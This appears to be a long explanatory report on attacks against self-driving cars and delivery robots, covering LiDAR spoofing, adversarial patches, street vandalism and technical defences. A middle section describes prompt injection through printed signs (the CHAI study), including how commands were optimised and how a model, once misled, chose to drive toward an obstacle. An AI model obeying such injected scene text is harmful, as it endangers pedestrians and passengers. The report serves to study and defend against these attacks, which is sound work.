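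The test was strict because it counted a detection only if the model placed a box accurately around the object, but a car might brake for a pedestrian even if it has the position slightly wrong. When Cao and colleagues averaged over looser and stricter standards, Frustum-ConvNet found 29% of the vehicles with their points removed, down from 78% with the points intact. That is better than the 6% it found under the strict standard, but still poor for a system with a working camera.

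A later review, *SoK* (2025), explains that a removal attack could lead to a collision if the fusion step relies mainly on the LiDAR and the attack continues with few interruptions while the car is close to the object. Developers can guard against this by letting the car brake on a confident camera detection alone, but this causes more false stops.

### What another kind of sensor adds

With a third sensor, the car can brake when at least two sensors detect an obstacle. At the same illustrative error rates, this rule misses about 0.12% of real obstacles and stops falsely in about 0.03% of empty scenes. If an attack hides an obstacle from one sensor, the other two both still detect it 96% of the time. If an attack shows one sensor a false obstacle, the car stops for it only about 2% of the time. One laser could defeat either two-sensor rule, but an attacker would now usually need to deceive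 two different sensors at once.

Radar is a good candidate for the third sensor because it works in fog and neither a printed pattern nor a laser affects it. But it locates objects less precisely than LiDAR and can barely detect a plastic cone. For a cone, the two-out-of-three rule again needs both the camera and the LiDAR, so blinding the LiDAR is enough to hide the cone. Attackers can also make radar measure false distances. Miura and colleagues demonstrated a low-cost way to do this in 2019, and the road-test team cites their attack as a reason not to treat fusion as a complete defence.

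Adding more LiDARs helps less than adding a different kind of sensor. The road-test team argues that a car's LiDARs mostly cover separate areas to avoid interfering with each other, so an attacker may need to blind only the one facing the obstacle. This argument may not apply to Waymo's current car, whose sensors have overlapping views. None of the teams could test Waymo's LiDARs, because the company doesn't sell them. The road-test team reported its findings to companies that use LiDAR in automated cars before publishing them.

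Adding more types of sensor makes many attacks harder but doesn't prevent them all, because the sensors don't always fail independently. Mirrors and specially shaped objects can cause different sensors to fail together. Training can also cause shared errors. If a developer's recordings contain few overturned trailers, the camera and LiDAR models may both fail to recognise one. Extra sensors don't help when the vehicle perceives an object correctly but responds badly, such as when its planning software keeps it from passing a box beside the road.

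Checks outside the perception system can sometimes catch its errors. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, found in a simulator that some driving programs used rules based on the car's GPS route to override a camera model's output when an attack had made it wrong. Such a rule can correct a wrong turn, but it can't detect a pedestrian the sensors have missed.

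Laser attacks are also still difficult. The device used at 60 km/h was costly, needed a straight, flat road, and had to stay in view of the car. Someone who only wants to stop a robotaxi can simply use a traffic cone instead. The greater concern is that an attack could hide a pedestrian from the car, but a car that detects jamming and slows down is less likely to hit someone.

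## Are cars driven by one learned model easier to mislead?

Most of the software tested so far is modular, with a perception system that passes a list of detected objects to a planner. Some newer cars instead use a single learned model that turns camera images directly into a path or steering commands, and some models can also read words in the street. These designs give attackers new options, such as a printed sign with a command on it. The main studies of these attacks don't compare single-model systems with modular ones of similar quality, so they can't show which kind is easier to mislead overall. They are more informative about what a car does once an attack has misled its model.

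### From separate modules to one model

Waymo's early software had many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green. In a modular design like this, each component passes a defined result to the next. An end-to-end system instead learns the whole process of turning sensor data into driving actions. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) says that Tesla, the British company Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, and that Tesla's uses only cameras.

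An end-to-end model can learn to use details that a list of objects would leave out. But the model may not produce such a list, so if it fails to stop for a truck, engineers can't always check whether the truck was on it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects pure end-to-end driving for this reason. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, told Axios that such systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios points out that the argument also suits Waymo's commercial interests, since the company's main advantage is a long head start.

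The designs overlap more than this dispute suggests. Waymo also trains its components together, so an error in the final path can lead to corrections in perception. But its model outputs objects and road layout in an explicit form that other software can check. Understanding AI finds that EMMA, a Waymo research model that predicts a future path from camera images, is similar to Tesla's and Wayve's systems as the companies describe them. The cars in Waymo's service add the faster sensor-fusion component to a model of this kind.

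Waymo considers vision-language models too slow to control a car in real time, so its own model gives the driving software "hints". For example, if a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, the model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. A diagram in Tsui's talk shows text prompts among the system's inputs and includes "rationales & text tokens". In another Waymo talk, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke showed a model answering whether a car could park in a certain spot at 4 pm on a Wednesday, presumably by reading the parking sign.

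### Signs with commands

Prompt injection is a common attack on chatbots in which someone puts instructions into text that the chatbot is only supposed to read, such as a web page. In *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tried the same attack using signs in a vehicle's surroundings.

To choose the words, the researchers had a language model propose short commands. They added each command to pictures of a scene, checked whether the target model gave the answer they wanted, and used the results to guide the next proposals. A further search varied the wording and colours together and favoured signs that worked in several pictures. The researchers did not need access to the target model's internal workings, but they assumed that an attacker knows the instructions its developer has given it and can test signs on it beforehand.

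The team attacked two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, open InternVL2.5 8B. In the driving task, the model received six pictures taken from around a car and answered a series of questions. A research program called DriveLM then turned the answers into an action, such as braking or turning left. The pictures came from real drives, and the team inserted the signs digitally. In the drone tasks, the model had to choose a safe rooftop for an emergency landing or find a particular police car. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows cover pictures the team had not used to design the signs.

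| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone search | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* reports a success rate of 81.8% "on driverless cars". This is GPT-4o's result on the pictures used to design the signs, and no driverless car was tested. InternVL's rate on the same pictures was 54.7%, which overstates the signs' effect because InternVL often gave the unsafe answer without any sign. On new pictures, signs raised the rate of unsafe answers by 18 percentage points for InternVL and 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues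 suggest that GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it reads text better.

The wording of a sign mattered more than its colours, but colour could still decide whether a command worked. GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians on a crossing when someone held up a plain sign telling the car to go, but it proceeded when the same word appeared in different colours. The researchers don't fully understand why appearance matters. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, which could make an attack less obvious to passers-by.

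For the robot-car test, the team put a second small robot in the car's way in a university corridor and placed a printed sign on or near it. GPT-4o identified that driving forward could cause a collision, but then interpreted the sign to mean that it was safe and chose to proceed.

The robot-car percentages come from photographs taken from the car's viewpoint and count the model's commands, not actual collisions. For comparison, the team removed the signs rather than showing one with harmless words, so the figures don't separate the effect of the written command from that of any unexpected sign. A closed-loop test with a simulated drone is stronger evidence that such a command can change what a machine does. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but landed on the dangerous one in 92% of flights with a sign.

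### Would a robotaxi obey?

Nobody has shown a robotaxi in service obeying such a sign. Burbano and colleagues used general-purpose models from 2024 and left models trained specifically for driving to later work. For the attack to matter on a robotaxi, several things would have to be true:

- A model that reads text influences how the car drives.
- The model treats words on an unofficial sign as an order, or as evidence that an action is safe.
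- A sign designed on some other model also works on the company's private one.
- Nothing else in the car blocks the resulting action.

Waymo's vision-language model influences the driving, but the company doesn't say how the model handles words on unofficial signs. A sign telling one of its cars to drive into a crowd would probably fail, because the LiDAR would still detect the people and the onboard safety system should reject the path. A sign indicating that the car should turn round might be more likely to work, because a collision check would have no reason to reject a safe detour. This is only an inference from Waymo's example of the burning vehicle.

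How easy it is to mislead a car with a pure end-to-end model depends largely on what checks surround the model. Axios doesn't report what checks Tesla, Wayve or Waabi use.

### Patterns on advertising panels

Patterns without words can also mislead vision-language models. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on three research models in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, a car travelling at 30 km/h approached a pedestrian on a crossing, and a nearby bus-shelter advertisement carried the pattern. In the other, a roadside billboard was meant to make a car on a motorway turn right into a concrete barrier.

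Fernandez and colleagues measured success as the share of frames in which the model recommended the chosen unsafe action. They did not report how often the car crashed.

| Model | Unsafe recommendation, no pattern | With pattern | Frames mentioning the pedestrian, no pattern | With pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
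| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of the crossing frames and recommended accelerating in 68.4%. These figures total 116.6%, so it did both in at least 16.6% of the frames. As with GPT-4o and the robot car, better detection alone would not have prevented these errors.

The unsafe recommendations lasted six to eight frames in a row on average, with half a second between frames. A rule that waits for the same output in three to five consecutive frames would therefore not filter them out. The attack was strongest between 10 and 25 metres from the panel and weaker close up. A car at 30 km/h can make an emergency stop in about 5 metres, so a correct recommendation late in the approach might still have prevented the car from hitting the pedestrian.

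The effect is surprisingly large because the panel took up only about 6% of the camera's width at 10 metres. Dolphins works with images 336 pixels wide, so the pattern would have been about 20 pixels across. Burbano and colleagues had much less success with a wordless pattern in their drone-landing task. A pattern covering 5.5% of the whole image fooled another vision-language model only 10% of the time, and one covering 64% fooled it 40% of the time. The models and tasks were different, but the contrast is a good reason to repeat the CARLA tests independently. *Physical Adversarial Infrastructure Attacks on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the same 76.0% for Dolphins, but it comes from the same group and seems to use the same experiments.

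### When the rest of the software intervenes

Wong and colleagues, who found that GPS rules could override a misled camera model, tested TCP, NEAT and Rails, three complete driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software. They left each agent's code unchanged and assumed that the attacker could inspect the agent's camera model but not its other parts. They put patterns into the simulated street and measured whether the car finished its route and stayed in its lane.

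Patterns designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. On TCP, the agent the researchers examined most closely, neither random noise nor a pattern made without allowing for the simulator's lighting stopped the car. The researchers had switched off realistic lighting on the pattern itself, so the result may not carry over to a printed pattern.

Patterns designed to steer the car failed on TCP and NEAT, even though they changed the path the models predicted. TCP has a rule that steers towards the next GPS point on the route if the model's path points too far away from it. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off, the attack pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT has a similar rule, but the attack still failed when they switched it off, probably because of the controller that turns the predicted path into steering commands. Wong and colleagues calculated that TCP's GPS rule alone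 made the steering attack impossible at 30% or more of the locations in the simulated town.

The agents resisted false turns better than false stops because they could check a turn against their planned route. The route can't show that a stop is false, since a pedestrian could step out anywhere. An end-to-end car may therefore be as easy to halt as one with an overcautious planner, even if its steering is well protected.

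Wong and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPS rules caused driving errors even when there was no attack. The rules also depend on the car knowing its position, which a laser attack on map matching can disrupt.

### Leading a car to another destination

An attacker who stays close to a car can repeatedly correct its course. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker driving in front of a self-driving car, with a screen on the back of the attacker's vehicle. The screen showed patterns meant to make the self-driving car steer left, steer right or go straight. A rear camera tracked the car's response, and software changed the pattern when the car drifted from the attacker's route.

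The tests covered 39 routes in the CARLA simulator with two agents, TCP and SimLingo, the second of which uses a vision-language model. An attack counted as successful if the victim came within about 6 metres of the attacker's chosen destination within about 10 minutes. The attack succeeded on 34 routes with each agent. Longer routes were harder to control. Across both agents, the attack succeeded in 25 of 26 trials with one junction and 20 of 26 with three.

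These results seem to conflict with TCP's resistance to steering attacks in the Leaderboard tests. Sun and colleagues used a different version of TCP and don't say whether it had the GPS rule. Their pattern also stayed in front of the camera and changed in response to the car, while Wong's was fixed in one place. Some of the effect may also have come from the victims simply following the vehicle ahead. Sun and colleagues don't report a simulated trial with the same lead vehicle and a blank screen, which would have shown how much the patterns contributed.

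They also tested a toy-sized car indoors, with a phone as the screen. The car largely steered left and right as they intended, but its only task was to go straight, so the test showed that they could control its steering, not that they could divert it from a destination.

In most of the simulated trials, the attacker had a copy of the victim's model or a similar one. Patterns designed on one version of TCP worked fairly well on two others: in eight trials, the victim car followed 79% to 100% of the attacker's route. Transferring a pattern between versions of TCP is much easier than transferring it to an unrelated private model.

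A filter that smooths suspicious parts of the image cut successful diversions from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. Four of the five failed attempts came near the end of the route, so a passenger could still have ended up far from their destination.

### Reading signs without obeying them

Developers could train a vision-language model to treat text in the scene as data rather than commands. The model would output the words on a sign, and the planner would determine whether they matter. This separation is hard to guarantee because the model converts the picture and its developer's instructions into the same kind of internal numbers and processes them together. Burbano and colleagues suggest training models to resist commands in the scene and filtering text from the images or the output, but they tested neither defence. They also warn that a car that ignored all text would miss road workers' signs.

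Another option is to limit which signs a car obeys. UC Santa Cruz says the team plans to study ways to authenticate written instructions. Burbano and colleagues note that authentication works best when a machine takes orders from a small, known group, such as a household. On a public street, however, a car may need to follow directions from a stranger at the scene of a crash.

A more practical rule might let unofficial text make the car more cautious but never less. A handwritten flood warning could slow the car or prompt it to request remote assistance, but a sign with an instruction to proceed could not make it ignore a pedestrian in its path. But anyone could still delay the car with a printed sign. The rule also would not protect against copies of official signs, such as the stop-sign T-shirt.

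An independent check on the car's actions only has to detect that the proposed path is dangerous, without deciding whether a sign is genuine. Suppose a sign makes the model choose an unsafe path 82% of the time, and a separate LiDAR-based check misses 1% of unsafe paths. The car then takes an unsafe path about 0.8% of the time. If the check instead relies on the same misled camera model and misses half of the unsafe paths, the car takes one 41% of the time.

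Waymo calls its onboard safety system independent and says the system applies physical limits and traffic laws. But in its 2025 description, Waymo says the main driving model also produces "signals for trajectory validation", and the company doesn't explain how much the safety system depends on them.

Such a check also has to avoid rejecting safe paths. If it examines 10 paths a second and wrongly rejects one in 100,000, it interrupts the car about every three hours.

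A collision check would not prevent the diversions that Sun and colleagues simulated, because most of the driving was normal and legal. The car would also need to compare its position with the planned route and notice repeated wrong turns. Sun and colleagues recommend this kind of long-term check, using maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors as well as cameras. One missed turn is ordinary, but several in a row behind the same vehicle would be a good reason for the car to pull over and ask for help.

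## How are delivery robots blocked, damaged and deceived?

One adult can stop a delivery robot by standing in front of it, kick it over or carry it off, without the planning needed to mislead a car's cameras. Nearly all the interference that reporters and police have recorded is this simple.

### Small machines among pedestrians

Avride makes the robots that deliver for Uber Eats in Philadelphia. Each costs about $10,000, carries up to 55 pounds (25 kg) and travels at up to 5 mph, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026). Serve Robotics, a larger operator, had over 2,000 robots at the end of 2025. Its newest model can reach 11 mph, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K*. Both companies' robots use cameras, LiDAR and ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance with sound.

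Low weight makes the robots easy to knock over. A sideways push starts to tip a machine when the force reaches

F = m × g × (w ÷ 2) ÷ h

where m is its mass, g is 9.8 metres per second squared, w is the distance between its left and right wheels, and h is the height of the push. For a 40 kg robot with wheels 50 cm apart, pushed 60 cm above the ground, the force is about 163 newtons, roughly what it takes to hold up a 17 kg suitcase. An 1,800 kg car with wheels 1.6 metres apart, pushed at 1.2 metres, needs about 72 times as much.

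A robot that has fallen over usually needs a person to lift it. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first*, a reprint of an October 2026 New York Times report, describes a robot in Los Angeles that could do most tasks on its own but could not stand up. Serve sends a staff member to a damaged robot, but a passer-by often gets there first.

The robots also need help on ordinary journeys. Serve's remote supervisors assist them at crossings and in conditions they can't handle. Some robots ask people nearby to press the button at a pedestrian crossing. In Washington state, one man refused and shouted that the machines take people's jobs, according to Spider's Web's *Roboty z jedzeniem ofiarami agresji. Wandali nie obchodzi, że czekasz na kebsa* (2026). He did nothing to the robot, but such refusals can delay robots that rely on strangers for help.

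### Blocking

Avride told Fox News that its robots usually "stop and wait" when someone interferes with them, and that most people lose interest within a minute or so. The robots' software, like the planners in robotaxis, gives way to people. A determined person can delay a robot for much longer. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) reports that Philadelphia police arrested the woman in October 2026. She said she usually delayed robots by 10 to 15 minutes, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*.

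Starship Technologies, which runs robots in Britain and the United States, said in 2023 that its robots try to go round anyone in their way or ask them to move, according to Interesting Engineering. On a narrow pavement, a person can keep blocking the robot by sidestepping as fast as it turns. A remote supervisor may not be able to push past either. Serve's robots brake automatically if a supervisor's command would cause a collision, which protects all pedestrians, even those blocking the robot on purpose.

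An object can block a robot for longer than a person would want to stand in its way. In Berkeley, California, students put a robot from the start-up Kiwibot behind a traffic barrier, and a courier who had collected a burrito for it to deliver had to go looking for it, according to The New York Times' *Burrito Delivered by Bot, as Long as Students Don’t Trap It* (2019). In Meersbrook, a suburb of Sheffield in England, residents put traffic cones behind Starship's robots at their charging stations to stop them from moving, according to a Russian report, *«Убирайтесь с нашей улицы»* ("Get off our street", 2026).

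### Kicking, tipping and lifting

Around midnight on Saturday 28 March 2026, a man in central Philadelphia kicked over an Avride robot, and a camera on a passing karaoke trolley recorded the attack. Avride's robots had been in the city for 18 days. Fox News, citing a local television station, reported that the people who attacked the robot then put it back on its wheels. Earlier that month, someone had sat on another Avride robot during a delivery.

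In Los Angeles, Jag Gonzalez found a robot face down on a downtown pavement and set it upright. Three hours later he saw a man kicking the same robot on another corner. A crowd in the city surrounded and beat a robot late at night after the 2025 World Series. In *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism*, Wilkins describes clips of people linked to a group of influencers beating a robot that belongs to Coco, a Los Angeles company.

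The Business Times reports two cases elsewhere in the year to October 2026. In Miami, a man tried to throw a robot off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves toppling a robot and slamming it on the pavement, and the video drew nearly 2.5 million views under the caption "Protecting the world from AI." The newspaper doesn't report what damage either robot suffered. In Leeds, England, two men threw a delivery robot into a bush. Spider's Web calls the men costumed partygoers and includes the case in a story about 2026, but Wilkins dates the footage to December 2025.

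Only the Sacramento men gave a reason, and they may have been more interested in getting views online. Lindsay Ouellette, a psychologist who studies how people treat robots, thinks that the hope of going viral encourages attacks and that the videos spread because people fear for their jobs. She also asked college students whether they would kick a delivery robot for $100, and one in five said they would consider some aggression. Their answers are weak evidence of what people do on the street, because the offer was hypothetical and nobody pays people there to attack robots.

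### Theft, paint and dirt

Thieves may want a delivery robot's food, the robot itself, or just to get rid of it. In 2023, videos from Los Angeles showed people forcing robots open to take their contents. The manager of a café in Hollywood said his staff had to remake stolen orders, but the café still got its money back. In Berkeley, a substitute teacher took a Kiwibot because he disliked seeing the robots around. Berkeleyside (2019) reports that officers made the robot move to work out which parked car it was in, and arrested the man on suspicion of grand theft.

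In Sheffield, vandals sprayed "off our streets" on two Starship robots soon after the service began. They also stuck strong tape on the machines and bent one robot's flagpole, which makes the robot visible to people nearby. In Philadelphia, someone wrote "DESTROY ME PLZ" on a robot that another person had sat on. Wilkins mentions a photograph of a robot in Los Angeles smeared with faeces, apparently from a nappy.

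Paint or dirt on a robot's body mostly just needs cleaning, but on a camera lens it can prevent the robot from moving safely. It is unclear from these accounts whether the paint or dirt covered a sensor. According to The Bold Italic's *Why Do I Want to Kick Those Cute Little Food-Delivery Robots?*, people did smear barbecue sauce on the sensors of a security robot that patrolled outside a San Francisco animal shelter, and the shelter stopped using the robot after repeated vandalism.

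Starship withdrew its delivery robots from Sheffield in August 2026, five months after launching there, according to Retail Gazette's *Starship Technologies delivery robots pulled from Sheffield after five-month trial* (2026). The company called the vandalism of its robots disappointing but said the trial had come to its natural end. The timing somewhat supports this explanation, because the vandalism made the news about a week after the launch and the robots kept running for months. Starship is reviewing the results before deciding whether to return, and outsiders can't tell how much the vandalism will affect that decision.

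### What the published rates measure

The best-known vandalism rate comes from Kiwibot. Its chief executive, Felipe Chávez, told The Bold Italic in about December 2019 that people had reported vandalism during about 1,600 of 80,000 deliveries in Berkeley, or 2%, although Wilkins and Spider's Web both connect the figure with 2020.

This figure counts deliveries with reported vandalism, so it leaves out unreported incidents and repeat attacks on the same trip. The total of 80,000 deliveries is also uncertain. A Kiwibot courier told The New York Times that he made nearly half his deliveries entirely on foot or by Segway. If that was typical, and the company included those orders in its total, robots made only about 40,000 of the deliveries and the vandalism rate was closer to 4%.

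Serve Robotics instead publishes a completion rate, which it gave as 99.8% in its results for 2025. NVIDIA, one of its suppliers, applies the figure to more than 100,000 deliveries in *Robotics and Edge AI*. At that rate, about 200 of every 100,000 deliveries failed. Jacobs writes in *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate* that Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, has used the figure to play down reports of hostility.

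But a robot can complete a delivery after someone has blocked, kicked or painted it. The completion rate also includes failures that have nothing to do with interference. Two invented fleets show how little it reveals:

| In 100,000 deliveries | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries with interference | 2,000 | 0 |
| Failures caused by interference | 100 | 0 |
| Failures from other causes | 100 | 200 |
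| Completion rate | 99.8% | 99.8% |

An operator whose robots suffer interference at Kiwibot's rate could publish the same number as one whose robots suffer none. Serve claimed 99.9% in 2023 in response to the thefts in Los Angeles. The small drop since then could be mostly rounding, so it doesn't show that attacks have become more common.

Police records can't show how often delivery robots are attacked. A spokesperson for the Philadelphia police said the force doesn't know about an attack unless someone reports it, and Kashani says Serve very rarely calls the police. The Business Times quotes an analyst's estimate that roughly 5,000 robots operate in the United States, mostly without incident, but it cites no public count of incidents to compare with that figure.

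Kiwibot's rate may not apply to today's city fleets either, because it comes from the streets around one university. Starship offered deliveries on more than 60 campuses until it decided in 2026 to move those 1,200 robots to cities, according to *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* (King, 2026). Students who see the same robots every day may treat them better or worse than strangers on a city street do. A useful comparison would count confirmed acts of interference per mile and per hour on the pavement.

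### Breakdowns and collisions without an attacker

Robots also damage themselves and other people's property. A video from Chicago shows a Serve robot covered in glass beside a broken bus shelter. The person who posted it said the robot had driven through the shelter's glass panel, but Landymore's *Delivery Robot Allegedly Smashes Through Bus Stop Window* notes that the video doesn't show the impact. Spider's Web reports that two robots broke bus shelters in the city and that nobody was hurt.

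In Miami, a Coco robot malfunctioned and stopped on a railway line, where a train destroyed it. Another Coco robot drove into a garden in East Hollywood, caught a low fence in its wheel and dragged it away. The resident chased the robot and tried to block it, but it kept trying to go round her, according to The Daily Beast's *Food Delivery Robot Wreaks Havoc in Client’s L.A. Yard*. Coco said one wheel had "lightly snagged" a wire border and that the company had offered to pay any costs.

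Elsewhere, robots have fallen down stairs, entered an active fire zone and, in at least one case, hit a self-driving car. A robot at the bottom of some steps may look vandalized, so anyone counting attacks needs the video or motion data from before the fall, both of which the companies hold.

### Residents' objections

Jacobs reports that over 3,000 people in Chicago signed a petition to ban delivery robots, saying the robots clutter pavements and endanger pedestrians. Daniel La Spata, who represents the city's 1st Ward, effectively barred Serve and Coco from operating there in February 2026. He cited a survey in which over 80% of residents opposed the robots, though such a survey may attract people with strong views. Ardashes Kassakhian, the mayor of Glendale, near Los Angeles, has proposed a pause. The Los Angeles City Council has asked its transport department to study how the robots affect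 pedestrians and accessibility.

The companies say they consult disability groups before starting a service. Coco also shares its robots' scans of the pavement with an app that helps people with impaired vision avoid obstacles. The scans may be useful on a familiar route, but they don't help a wheelchair user when a robot has stopped in a narrow gap. Serve lists accessibility complaints among the risks to its business.

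Serve defends the safety of its robots by arguing that they are much lighter and slower than the cars they could replace. That is a good argument about road deaths, but pedestrians did not share the pavement with those cars. The robots' speed also matters to pedestrians, because a robot has nearly five times as much kinetic energy at 11 mph as at 5 mph.

Residents also object to the cameras and to the loss of delivery jobs. A business owner in Sheffield found it sinister that a private company's robots patrolled the streets with so many sensors, and asked what happened to the data. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that there is no evidence that Philadelphia's robots work with the police, but other companies have given officers footage from theirs. In its annual report, Serve also describes licensing video and LiDAR data as an unproven business. Coco says that every 10 robots create one engineering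 job, but that figure leaves out how many couriers the robots replace.

Eunisses Hernandez, a Los Angeles councillor, believes that residents attack the robots because they feel frustrated and left behind by AI. If she is right, settling some of these complaints could reduce the damage, but nobody has tested this. It probably would not have stopped a drunk person from kicking a robot at midnight.

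### Could someone deceive a delivery robot?

Nearly all the deception experiments in earlier sections used cars, simulators or laboratory robots. Applying their results to delivery robots in service therefore requires inference, and has to account for the robots' speed.

A slow robot needs little room to stop, about 0.8 metres from 5 mph (8 km/h) and 4 metres from 11 mph if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. If a printed pattern hid an object only from a distance, a robot travelling at 5 mph could still stop in time after detecting the object from 2 metres away. But low speed also makes a sensor easier to hit with a laser. Early laser attacks on cars worked only up to 5 km/h. Delivery robots at 5 mph are only a little faster, and they often stand still at kerbs. However, an attacker would have trouble keeping a beam on a low sensor with people walking past.

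The small Autoware vehicle that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues misled with a laser is more like a delivery robot than a full-sized car is, but it detected obstacles with LiDAR alone. Serve's and Avride's robots also have cameras and ultrasonic sensors. A laser shouldn't affect an ultrasonic sensor, so such a robot might still stop in time at low speed if its software gives that sensor priority over the LiDAR.

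Position errors are a bigger problem on a pavement than on a wide road. Nagata and colleagues used false LiDAR points to cause errors of more than 4.2 metres. On a pavement 2 metres wide, an error that large could make a robot treat the road as its path, unless its cameras detected the kerb. Such errors can also be accidental. In 2019, Kiwibot's GPS was so imprecise that couriers and customers sometimes had to look for the robots behind bushes.

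Printed commands like those Burbano and colleagues tested would work on a delivery robot only if it used a model that reads signs and the signs' wording could affect its movement.

A mistake at a crossing could do the most harm, because it can put the robot in front of traffic. Avride says its robots recognise traffic lights, so one that misread a red light might enter the road. A remote supervisor could catch the error, but probably sees the crossing through the same cameras, which dirt or tape can cover. A person could also strand a robot in the road just by blocking it halfway across, much as a breakdown stranded the robot on the railway in Miami. Operators can reduce this risk by having the robot wait until the whole crossing is clear, and by letting a supervisor back it out.

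### Locks, alarms and friendly faces

Avride, Serve and Starship lock the food compartment. Avride and Serve customers open it with an app, and Serve customers can also use a code. A lock keeps passersby from simply lifting the lid, but the Los Angeles thieves forced the lock, and it can't stop anyone from carrying off the whole robot. A stronger lock might only lead a determined thief to break a $10,000 robot to get the food.

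Alarms and tracking are more useful for recovering a robot than for protecting it. Serve fits its outdoor robots with duplicate location trackers, and Avride's robots alert a remote operator to tampering. The operator can watch through the robot's sensors and direct staff to it, but can't pick it up. In the Berkeley theft, a remote-controlled wheel helped find the stolen robot. Starship also uses loud sirens, which may embarrass a prankster but could make the prank more entertaining for someone filming it.

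Starship's robots carry 12 cameras, which can help identify an attacker. The cameras deter only people who expect someone to act on the pictures, and Philadelphia police did not investigate when people kicked and sat on delivery robots, even though videos of both had spread. More cameras would also give residents more reason to object to surveillance.

Many companies try to make their robots likeable. Kiwibot's had screens that showed winks and hearts, and Serve gives its robots round white eyes and human names. Serve's robots also slow down near people and turn slightly to signal where they are going. Kate Darling, an MIT researcher who studies people's emotional ties to robots, told The Bold Italic that movement and faces make people respond to an object as if it were alive. She thinks this may also make some people enjoy kicking a robot more, while knowing it feels nothing. Kiwibot's 2%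 rate came from robots with friendly faces, but there is no similar fleet of plain robots to show whether the faces helped.

Routes and working hours may matter more. Avride's robots were supposed to stop at 10 pm in Philadelphia, so the one that someone kicked over at midnight was apparently out two hours late. An operator could use its incident records to keep robots away from bars at closing time, or from streets where people have attacked them repeatedly. Avoiding the busiest pavements would also address one of La Spata's and Kassakhian's concerns. But the operator would lose some orders and might concentrate the robots and the complaints on quieter streets.

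Designers can make a robot harder to tip by placing heavy parts such as the battery lower. For the 40 kg robot in the earlier example, lowering the centre of mass from 35 to 20 cm raises the work needed to tip it from about 31 joules to 47, which is still no more than it takes to lift a 5 kg bag by a metre. A robot this light will sometimes fall whatever its shape, so it also needs to be easy to recover. Handles would help passers-by such as Gonzalez, and a tilt sensor could alert the operator and trigger a spoken request for help. A self-righting mechanism would add weight and cost, and could hurt someone standing close by. Before the robot drives off after a fall, its software should also check that the impact hasn't shifted a camera or LiDAR, because if a sensor points a few degrees off, the robot will misjudge the position of everything that sensor detects.

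## Which technical defences hold up, and how are they tested?

A lock or a low-mounted battery helps a delivery robot withstand rough treatment, but neither prevents a model from misclassifying what the camera records. To defend against that, developers can train the model on attacks, remove suspicious patterns from its input, or check its output against other evidence. Some of these defences do well in published tests, but most of the tests use still images, and many assume the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

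### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, a developer adds attacked images to a model's training data and labels them correctly. In symbols, the developer looks for the model settings θ that minimise

E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

where x is an image, y its correct label, f the model, and δ a change that the attacker could make. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the training images. For each image, an inner search finds the most harmful change, and the training then adjusts the model to withstand it.

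Adversarial training doesn't slow down the finished model, but training takes much longer because of the inner search. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* puts the computation for a ten-step search at about 23 times that of running the model once. Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists 47% as the best result of one such method on pictures of small traffic lights, but this is hard to interpret without the same model's score before the training.

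Protection also depends on which attacks the developer includes in training. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, retrained three patch-finding programs on a large, mixed collection of patches, then tested them against a kind they had left out. The object detectors' average precision at finding people rose from 4 to 71 with the retrained SAC, but only from 18 to 22 with the retrained Ad-YOLO.

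### Finding and removing patches

A patch remover searches each image for areas that don't look like part of a natural scene, covers or repaints them, and passes the result to the detector. Zheng and colleagues compared nine defences of this general kind on 11 detectors, using patches from 13 attack methods meant to hide people. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision was 30.7. The best three defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76. NutNet was also among the faster ones, while PAD took about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a moving car.

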